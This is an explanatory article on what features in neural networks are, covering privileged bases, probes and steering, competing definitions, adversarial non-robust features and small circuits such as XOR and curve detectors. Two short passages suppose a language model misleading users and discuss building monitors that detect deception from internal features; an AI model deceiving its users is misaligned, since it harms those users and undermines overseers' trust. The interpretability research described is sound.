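# Features in Neural Networks: What They Are, How They Are Learned, and How Representations Decompose into Them

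## Networks, activations and the origin of the word feature

In the study of neural networks, a feature is a property of the input whose value the network encodes in its internal activity, such as how curved an edge in a photograph is or whether a sentence is in French. Modern networks learn these properties rather than having programmers specify them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit the data. For any given input, the trained network's internal activity is a set of long lists of unlabelled numbers. Many researchers think each list is a combination of features that the right methods can separate. This idea predates modern networks and goes back to the statistics of pattern recognition and to experiments on the eyes of frogs.

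### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes several weighted sums of them, each with its own weights and an added constant (the bias). It then passes each sum through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer with input x, weight matrix W, bias b and nonlinear function σ computes a = σ(Wx + b). The list a is the layer's activation vector, each of its coordinates is a neuron, and the mapping from the network's inputs to these vectors is the representation at that layer. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

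In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network small enough to check by hand to detect whether a row of six binary digits reads the same in both directions. No single digit is evidence either way, so a weighted sum of the digits is not enough. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the network had learned a solution that uses two neurons between input and output. The weights into the first neuron were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at equal distances from the middle cancel, so every symmetrical row gives a sum of zero, and a negative bias keeps the neuron off. The second neuron has nearly the same weights with the signs flipped. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical row sums to zero. For example, the row 100000 gives 14.2 in the first neuron and −14.2 in the second,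 so the first turns on. The activation vector formed by these two neurons therefore shows whether the row is symmetrical, which no single digit does.

An activation vector with d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction in that space is a list v of d weights. The amount of activation along the direction is the dot product v·a, the sum of the products of matching entries. A neuron is the simplest case, where v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but a property may equally lie along a direction that gives every coordinate a small weight. The usual example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction that tracks gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also uses this example.

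The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes something from weighted sums of the vector's entries and adds the result back to the vector. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and the MLP layers between them contain neurons of the kind described above. At any depth, the vector is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

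### Why some axes are special

Whether a single coordinate is worth interpreting depends on what the network does with it. Suppose a layer has no nonlinear function, so its activation vector is W₁x and the next layer computes W₂W₁x. For any rotation M, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, which undoes the rotation. The network still gives the same output for every input, although every coordinate of the activation vector may have changed. There is no point in asking what the third coordinate of such a layer represents, because another network with a different third coordinate computes the same function.

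Rotating a vector and then rotating it back can change the result if a nonlinear function acts on it in between. A ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinate axes are no longer interchangeable with other directions. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, and many reserve the word "neuron" for them.

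By this argument, a transformer's running vector has no special axes, since layers only take weighted sums of it and add to it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. They rotated the running vector at random and adjusted every weight matrix connected to it to compensate. The model's error changed only slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs that start from different random weights.

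The same experiments found that some coordinates of the running vector do stand out in ordinary trained models. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. A randomly oriented representation would have spread such values thinly over all the coordinates. Models trained with rotations built in learned just as well and did not show the effect in the running vector. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. Training can therefore produce special axes even where the architecture gives no reason for them. Special axes make it sensible to ask what a neuron responds to, but they do not guarantee that features lie along them.

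### Where the word comes from

In statistics and early computer vision, a feature was a measurement that somebody had chosen, such as the length of a petal or the number of closed loops in a handwritten digit. The program learned only how to weigh the measurements. The perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, had the same division of labour, with "feature analysers" whose connections its designers fixed by hand. Block, Nilsson and Duda (1963), in *Determination and detection of features in patterns*, tried to find features automatically. Given a collection of patterns, they looked for a set of simpler patterns that could be superposed in different combinations to produce each original. They gave two algorithms for restricted cases but did not solve the general problem of finding the smallest such set. Researchers now work on recognisably the same problem, with activation vectors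 in place of patterns, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that reconstruct each vector by combining a few vectors from a large learned set.

Physiologists had meanwhile come to the word separately. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while moving black disks and strips across the inside of a grey hemisphere. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that excited it most, then for the aspect of that stimulus that caused the response, so that changing everything else made little difference. They found four main kinds of fibre. One responded to a sharp edge that moved in and stayed, another to small dark objects with a curved outline, a third to moving edges, and a fourth to a general dimming. Changing the brightness of the scene about 300-fold barely affected the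 responses. They wrote that earlier recordings had already shown that each fibre "measures a certain feature of the whole distribution of light" in its patch of the retina.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to bars of light at a particular angle. *Perception and Reality*, which argues for a different theory of vision, describes the obvious interpretation that the brain extracts features from the image and combines them in a series of steps. This view carried over to artificial networks, as did much of the frog experiment's method. Researchers still show an artificial neuron many different inputs and look for what the ones that activate it most strongly have in common.

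*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each entity, with distributed ones, where each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. In their account, an active unit stands for a "microfeature" of the item. Distributed representations help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections from the units active for chimpanzees, and many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. This depends on similar concepts having similar patterns, and *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* points out that in earlier demonstrations the experimenter had chosen those patterns, which meant a good part of the task was done by hand.

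Back-propagation, the training method that Rumelhart and colleagues described, removed the need for that choice. Their second example used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. The input was a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), and the output was whoever completed the statement. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked any two people as alike. The network had to represent the person using only six neurons. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible statements, one of the six distinguished English from Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also completed the four statements held back from training. Four statements are a small test, and the experimenters had made unneeded weights decay so that the rest would be easier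 to interpret. Still, the data did not specify nationality, generation or branch, and the network learned to encode them because they helped with the task. Most current work uses "feature" in this sense, to mean a measurement that the network has learned to make.

### Probes and interventions

Modern networks are too large for anyone to interpret by reading through their weights, and individual activations can be hard to interpret too. In an imaginary image network with a layer of two numbers, yellowness adds to the activation vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and roundness adds along (0.8, −0.6). A lemon with yellowness 2 and roundness 1 then has the activation vector 2(0.6, 0.8) + 1(0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). The coordinates match the lemon's yellowness and roundness only by coincidence, because each coordinate depends on both properties.

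A probe is a simple model trained to read a property off activation vectors. Here a weighted sum is enough. With weights 0.6 and 0.8, it gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, the lemon's yellowness. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a "yellow" feature in the same way to model how later layers extract information. In practice, researchers don't know the right weights beforehand, so they fit them to activation vectors from many pictures of known colour and check the result on pictures left out of the fitting.

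A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. For example, subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the lemon's vector leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has yellowness 0 and roundness still 1. The later layers then run as usual. If the output changes from "lemon" to "lime", the later layers were using that direction. If it stays the same, they may not have been using it, or they may also get the colour from somewhere else. Adding a vector to push the output in a chosen direction is called steering.

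### The view that a representation consists of features

The lemon was easy because its activation vector was defined as an amount of yellowness plus an amount of roundness. Much current research assumes that real networks resemble the lemon in that the activation vector at each layer consists of features, each a function of the input or of features in earlier layers. An early layer might encode edges, a later one curves computed from the edges, and a still later one wheels computed from the curves. Masip and colleagues describe something close to this as the core premise of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. In the most common version, the vector is also the sum of its features, as it was for the lemon. Elhage and colleagues treat this as separate from, and stronger than, decomposability, their term for being able to understand the vector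 in pieces.

Even the weaker property makes a layer much easier to understand. Suppose a layer encodes 300 independent yes-or-no properties. They can occur in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could learn what the layer does by going through its states one at a time. If the properties are separable, there are only 300 things to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this to reverse-engineering a computer program. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are, and likewise a weight in a network means nothing until one knows what it connects. A programmer can make sense of the program because the computer's memory divides into variables. Olah once favoured studying only realistic inputs, which fill a small part of the space of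 possible ones, but gave this up on the grounds that they still vary in far too many ways. For example, an arbitrary object can enter a photograph from any side.

Monitoring AI systems is one practical reason to look for features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the hope that access to a model's internal workings will help people understand and control it. Suppose a developer wants a warning whenever a language model is about to mislead a user. The exact activation vector from an earlier incident will almost certainly never recur, so the monitor has to look for a component of it that means the same thing each time it appears. A probe for one known property requires only that the property be readable from the activations, but a claim to have checked everything a model represents and found nothing dangerous requires the complete list of features.

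None of this is evidence that networks actually work this way. Another problem is that the view, as stated, can hardly be false. The activation of every neuron is a function of the input, so if any function of the input can count as a feature, every layer trivially consists of features, namely its neurons. The view has content only if features must meet some further requirement, such as being recognisable to people or impossible to split further, and researchers have not agreed on what that requirement should be.

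## Five definitions of a feature

Five definitions of a feature are in common use: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network, a variable in the algorithm the network carries out, or a property whose representation researchers can manipulate to change the network's behaviour. All five cover easy cases such as the curvature of an edge, but harder cases meet some of the definitions and not others. Papers also differ over which part of the network they call a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

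### Any function of the input

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the broadest definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where a feature is any function that maps an input to a real number. For convenience, they shift and scale each function to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry an animal looks in a photograph is a feature in this sense. So are a function that equals 1 if the number of red pixels is prime and 0 otherwise, and one that picks out a single photograph from all others.

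This breadth is useful in a theory of what networks could learn, but it doesn't help describe what a particular network has learned. As Elhage and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures of them. But if s = cat + car and d = cat − car, then cat = (s + d)/2 and car = (s − d)/2, so neither the definition nor the algebra makes one pair more basic than the other. Elhage and colleagues still think one pair is more basic, because the same features form reliably in different networks.

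In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) narrow the definition to abstract properties that are relevant to the task. The value of a feature for an input I is still f(I). Their examples include whether a sentence contains a certain phrase and whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. This definition suits their experiments because they choose which properties a network must output, so they know which ones are relevant. It excludes much less in a language model, because almost any property of a text can affect which word comes next. A network also may not use a property that is relevant to its task. For example, wheels are relevant to recognising cars, but a network might rely on roads instead.

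### A property people can understand

Many papers define features as properties that people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), for example, describes them as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode. Most features researchers have found fit this description, perhaps partly because researchers look for things they can recognise. Elhage and colleagues reject it as a definition because a network could discover a property that people don't yet understand. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed. Under this definition, that structure would become a feature only once a chemist understood it, which would be strange.

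Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that image classifiers routinely rely on such properties. They were studying adversarial examples, images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. They proposed that the changes often alter patterns that people can't see but that predict the right answer in ordinary images. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

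Their framework measures how useful a feature is and how well its usefulness survives an attack. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature f is its average agreement with the label:

E[y · f(x)]

A feature is ρ-useful if this average is at least ρ, for some positive ρ. To measure robustness, an adversary first changes each image x by whichever permitted amount δ does the most damage:

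E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)]

The feature is γ-robustly useful if this second average is at least γ, where γ is positive. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive first average but a negative second one.

Suppose furriness has a usefulness of 0.8 and the adversary can reduce that by at most 0.1. Its usefulness under attack is then 0.7. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might have a usefulness of 0.3, but tiny changes to all those pixels add up, and the adversary might reduce that by 0.5. The pattern's usefulness under attack is then −0.2, so it points to the wrong class.

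To find out whether such patterns are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that any person would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

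In one version, they picked the target class at random. In the other, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, for example labeling every dog "cat". A network trained on this second version that learned only from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and for a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

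| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

The random version is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on the random-label images using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. When trained on the images with fixed wrong labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

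Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have no useful pattern behind them. Nakkiran searched for image changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task, then trained a new network on the changed images, labeling every image of a given class with the same wrong class. The new network scored 2.5% on the true classes and 75.9% on the wrong ones, so it had learned the visible objects under the wrong names. With ordinary adversarial changes, the scores were 23.7% and 40.4%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they agreed adversarial examples exist both with and without useful patterns behind them, and had never meant to claim otherwise.

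Later work supports that reading. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. Accuracy dropped to 11.3% and 7.8% when they used changes that fool only one network. They also found that when attackers can make only very small changes, a sizeable share of successful attacks exploit quirks of the particular network being attacked. With larger changes, most attacks alter patterns that predict the class.

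Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network that learned only from invisible patterns scored 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%. An ordinary network scored 88.6%, and one trained to withstand adversarial changes scored 76.1%. On blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the robust network did better than the ordinary one, scoring 45.8% against 24.9%. The invisible patterns therefore help a good deal as long as new images resemble the training images.

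Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help a classifier without capturing anything important about the image. They tested the patterns on networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches or removing noise, then fitted a linear probe to recognise the classes. They scored each result relative to the same method's result on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst score across four training methods was 0.79 for images containing robust features and 0.31 for images containing non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. That may well be right, but the classifier still uses those shortcuts, so an account of it that listed only the properties people understand would leave out part of how it reaches its answers.

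The replies also exposed problems with the formal framework that come from counting any function as a feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one and got a function that counts as useful and non-robust, even though it reveals nothing new about the data. Ilyas and colleagues answer that such mixtures couldn't have produced their results, because the attack would flip only the useless part and the useful part would then teach the new network the wrong class. Nakkiran's objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, a function could equal furriness on every natural photograph and minus furriness on everything else. Nakkiran therefore calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. This criticism doesn't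 undermine the experiments, because they measure what networks learn, regardless of which functions the definition allows.

### A property that would get its own neuron

Elhage and colleagues had another definition in mind when they wrote their paper. They define a feature as a property of the input that any large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curvature qualifies because vision models above a certain size reliably contain neurons that respond to curves. A property can count even if nobody understands it, so the definition can cover any that AlphaFold has learned and people don't yet understand. It also counts cats and cars as features but not their sum, provided that large networks have a neuron for each and none for the sum.

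The definition assumes that each feature has some size beyond which networks give it its own neuron, but this size depends on the feature, and no single size has to be enough for all of them. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus, and they expect that even arbitrarily large networks can have many features that share neurons.

This definition is hard to apply because it depends on networks that nobody has trained. Suppose a researcher looks for a sarcasm neuron in a language model and finds only neurons that respond to sarcasm and several other things. Either sarcasm isn't a feature or the model is too small. If a model ten times larger doesn't have a sarcasm neuron either, the same two explanations remain. A search can therefore confirm a feature but never rule one out. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition helps with curves, which people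 have already found in many networks, but not with the much more common features that people only suspect or observe in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The hope is that a larger network would separate those features where a polysemantic neuron mixes them. This assumes that the neuron mixes them because the network is too small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that the fact that a neuron responds to several things doesn't show that superposition is the cause.

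Elhage and colleagues also call their definition "slightly circular". For example, if an enormous network has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, it could be a polysemantic neuron that hasn't yet separated, or a neuron dedicated to the single feature cat + car. Deciding between these requires already knowing what counts as a single property. The network also needs suitable training data, since one trained only on records of chess games would never develop a neuron for curves in photographs, however large it was.

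### A variable in the network's algorithm

Interpretability researchers often describe a feature as a basic variable in the algorithm the network carries out. This fits Olah's comparison of features to the variables of a computer program. It also fits the aim *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets for the field, to translate a network's computations into algorithms people can understand. On this view, whether "cat" or "cat + car" is the feature depends on which one later layers use.

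This assumes that the network has one algorithm. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs, but they use different intermediate variables and lead to different representations.

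One might hope that the weights would settle which route a given network takes, but they don't always. Take a network with two binary inputs x and y and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂, which equals XOR for all four possible inputs. On one reading, h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, h₂ detects whether both are, and the network subtracts twice h₂ from the count. But the output also equals (h₁ − h₂) − h₂, and h₁ − h₂ is 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so the network could equally be computing "or" minus "both". Both readings are exactly right for the same weights, so whether someone picks the count or "or" as the variable depends on whether they look for variables in single neurons or in logical operations.

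Researchers ran into a related problem with a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents each number by sines and cosines. Researchers first concluded that its MLP layer multiplies these together, as in the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They confirmed this by checking every possible input, but did not establish how a layer of ReLUs could multiply. A later guess was that the layer approximates (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 with straight-line segments and subtracts the second from the first, since the exact difference is xy. Further work found instead that the neurons together approximate an integral of trigonometric functions that has the right value. Multiplication remained a correct description of what the layer achieves, but the accounts differed on the variables inside it.

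That network was small enough to test completely. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks like this one are probably the only ones so far whose true variables anyone can name with much confidence. For larger networks, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists identifiability, meaning whether the evidence can single out one explanation, among the field's main limitations. It also treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a particular behaviour and set of examples.

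### A property that researchers can manipulate

In practice, most researchers use a weaker definition that doesn't require the true algorithm. They call a property of the input a feature if the network represents it and changing the representation alters the network's behaviour in a sensible way. A well-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* identifies this possibility of intervention as what the field's various uses of "feature" have in common. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use a still broader definition, which includes any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network.

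Researchers can already apply this definition to existing networks. Its weakness is that a manipulation may have the expected effect for a different reason than the researcher thinks. In the imaginary fruit network, the lemon has yellowness 2, roundness 1 and the activation vector (2, 1). Suppose a lime has yellowness 0 and roundness 3, so its activation vector is 3(0.8, −0.6) = (2.4, −1.8). A researcher who wants a direction for colour subtracts the lemon's vector from the lime's and gets (0.4, −2.8). Adding this to a lemon's vector makes the network answer "lime", and the researcher concludes that the network tells the fruits apart by colour, even though the added vector also changes roundness.

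But suppose the later layers don't use colour and output "lime" whenever roundness is above 2. The researcher's direction worked only because limes are rounder as well as greener. Removing the yellowness alone leaves the roundness at 1, and the network still outputs "lemon". Intervening on colour and shape separately would reveal the mistake, but the researcher would have to think of testing shape.

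A manipulation can also succeed when no property underlies it. Nakkiran constructed changes to images that made the attacked network give the chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, because they exploited a peculiarity of one set of weights. These were changes to pixels, but a large change to an activation vector may also produce a state that never occurs when the network runs normally, and the network's response may then reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists such interventions among the field's limitations.

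### Red eggs, blue cubes and the spectrum of descriptions

People can describe a layer's features in several ways, even when they know exactly what the layer contains. Suppose a network classifies twenty pictures of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes by the type of object they show. One of its layers has two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube is therefore (1, 1), a red egg (1, −1), a blue cube (−1, 1) and a blue egg (−1, −1).

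The obvious description is that the layer has two features, colour and shape. Another is that it has four features, one for each type of object, and that exactly one of them is active at a time. In this description, the "red cube" feature has the direction (1, 1), and its activation is 1 for red cubes and 0 for everything else. A third description lists the twenty pictures with the vector for each. All three give the right vector for every picture.

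Most of the five definitions don't settle whether the features are colour and shape or the four object types. All of these are functions of the input that people can understand. Researchers can turn a red cube into a blue one by flipping the sign of the first number or, equivalently, by removing the "red cube" direction and adding the "blue cube" one. The algorithmic definition favours colour and shape if the next layer uses the two numbers separately, but the choice is less clear if each neuron in that layer responds to one type of object.

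One response is to place the descriptions on a spectrum. At one end is pure memorisation, with a feature for each case. In the middle is case analysis, which sorts inputs into groups that the network treats alike. At the other end are the variables of the actual computation. On this view, "feature" can refer to any point on the spectrum, as long as everyone knows which one is meant, and the best choice depends on the purpose. Celebrity birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that knows them has probably memorised each one, and a list is then the right description. Case analysis is useful for testing, because if a network behaves the same way within each of the four types and differently between them, a tester can check four groups instead of every possible picture.

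The main objection is that these descriptions agree only on the cases already examined. Suppose the training pictures had included no blue cubes. The description in terms of colour and shape would still predict that a blue cube's vector is (−1, 1), the blue egg's vector plus the red cube's minus the red egg's. A list of the three types seen so far, or of the pictures themselves, gives no prediction about a fourth type that could be tested. The prediction from colour and shape could be wrong, since a network that had memorised its training pictures might respond to a blue cube in some unrelated way, but a picture of a blue cube would reveal the error.

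For a monitor that has to recognise deception in new conversations, this objection seems decisive against features that only label memorised cases. It is weaker against case analysis, if new inputs fall into the old groups. In practice, real pictures also vary in ways other than colour and shape, such as how furry an egg is or how translucent a cube is. A sparse autoencoder may therefore rebuild the activation vectors more accurately with one direction per type, or even one per picture, than with directions for colour and shape. A larger dictionary could then push the result towards memorisation.

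### Leaving the definition open

Elhage, Olah and colleagues say they aren't strongly attached to their own definition, and that it is probably important not to settle on one too early. They cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which a class argues over the rule that a solid's number of corners, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The class has to decide whether the rule is false or the hollow cube isn't the kind of solid the rule was about, and the students learn what the rule requires by arguing about such cases. Fixing the definition of a solid at the start would have hidden the problem. The study of features may be at a similar stage. If researchers had defined features early on as properties people can understand, they might have dismissed the results of Ilyas and colleagues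 as noise.

Because "feature" has several definitions, people can disagree without noticing that they are talking about different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a confusion between the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the network that carries information, and its content, which is what the information is about. "Feature" can mean either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026, title shortened) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder. By that definition, a unit labeled "coffee" that responds to coffins is a feature with a bad label. Someone who defines a feature as a property that people can understand might not count it as a feature at all. The two sides of the argument over adversarial examples also used different definitions. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function that turns an image into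 a number, while Li and colleagues define it as a filter that turns an image into another image.

The choice of definition can also reverse an experimental result. Lee and colleagues discuss a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes predicted from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the network didn't represent the board linearly. When the researchers instead defined the feature as whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, probes on the same network and games reached 99%.

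## Features computed from other features

Each layer works only with what earlier layers supply, so a feature deep in a network is a function of simpler features. In the easiest case, each neuron carries one feature. The value of feature j in layer l is then

fⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ fᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + bⱼ)

where the sum runs over the features of the previous layer and f⁽⁰⁾ is the input itself. If the weight wⱼᵢ is positive, feature i excites feature j, and if it is negative, feature i inhibits feature j.

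The formula also works for features that lie along directions. If feature i adds fᵢdᵢ to the activation vector, a neuron with incoming weights wⱼ receives Σᵢ (wⱼ·dᵢ)fᵢ, so the dot product replaces the single weight. For example, a neuron that takes input only from the first coordinate in the imaginary fruit network has a weight of 0.6 from yellowness and 0.8 from roundness. For the lemon, it receives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

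*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of linked features and the weights between them. Interpreting a weight requires knowing what it connects, so polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

### Two networks for XOR

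XOR is a small function that needs intermediate features, because a single neuron can't compute it directly from the inputs. A single neuron computes s(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y + b and turns on when s is positive. For any weights and bias, s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1), because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. If the neuron is on for both inputs where XOR is true, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is also positive, and the neuron is on for an input where XOR is false.

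Two neurons can compute the XOR of binary features x and y in more than one way. The counting network from the previous section outputs ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1). A difference network outputs ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), where one neuron detects x without y and the other detects y without x.

| x, y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | Counting output | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Difference output |
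| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree on every row, but the activation vectors contain different information. In the counting network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the vector (1, 0), so no probe could recover which input was 1. The difference network gives those two inputs different vectors but produces (0, 0) for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe can therefore find the feature "both inputs are 1" in the counting network but not in the difference network, and no one could learn this from the outputs alone.

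The two networks can give different outputs on inputs other than 0 and 1. With x = y = 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. But if a network has only received zeros and ones, a researcher has to think of testing other values.

### Edges, curves and dog heads

Researchers found the first detailed circuits in image networks. InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two of its features is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

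*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a small-circle detector in an early layer, built from neurons that respond to edges and lines. Edges excite this detector when they are at right angles to a line drawn out from its centre. Another neuron responds to the same kinds of edges when they are parallel to such a line, so it detects lines that diverge from a point.

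Curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full range. They get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. If the later detector's orientation is rotated by 90 degrees, the pattern of weights is too.

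To test this account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built curve detectors by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. These neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations roughly as the trained ones do. That similarity alone would show only that the method can work, since the XOR networks also match each other's behaviour. The test is persuasive because the researchers first worked out the method from the trained weights. However, Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

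In InceptionV1, a four-layer circuit for detecting dog heads resembles the difference network. It has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to either orientation. The network could have simply responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more careful method. They also report that some parts of the head influence the later neurons directly, bypassing the two pathways.

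### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a better test than image classification because the task is completely defined, whereas nobody knows in advance what algorithm an image classifier should use. Researchers needed several attempts to explain the middle layer of networks trained on modular addition.

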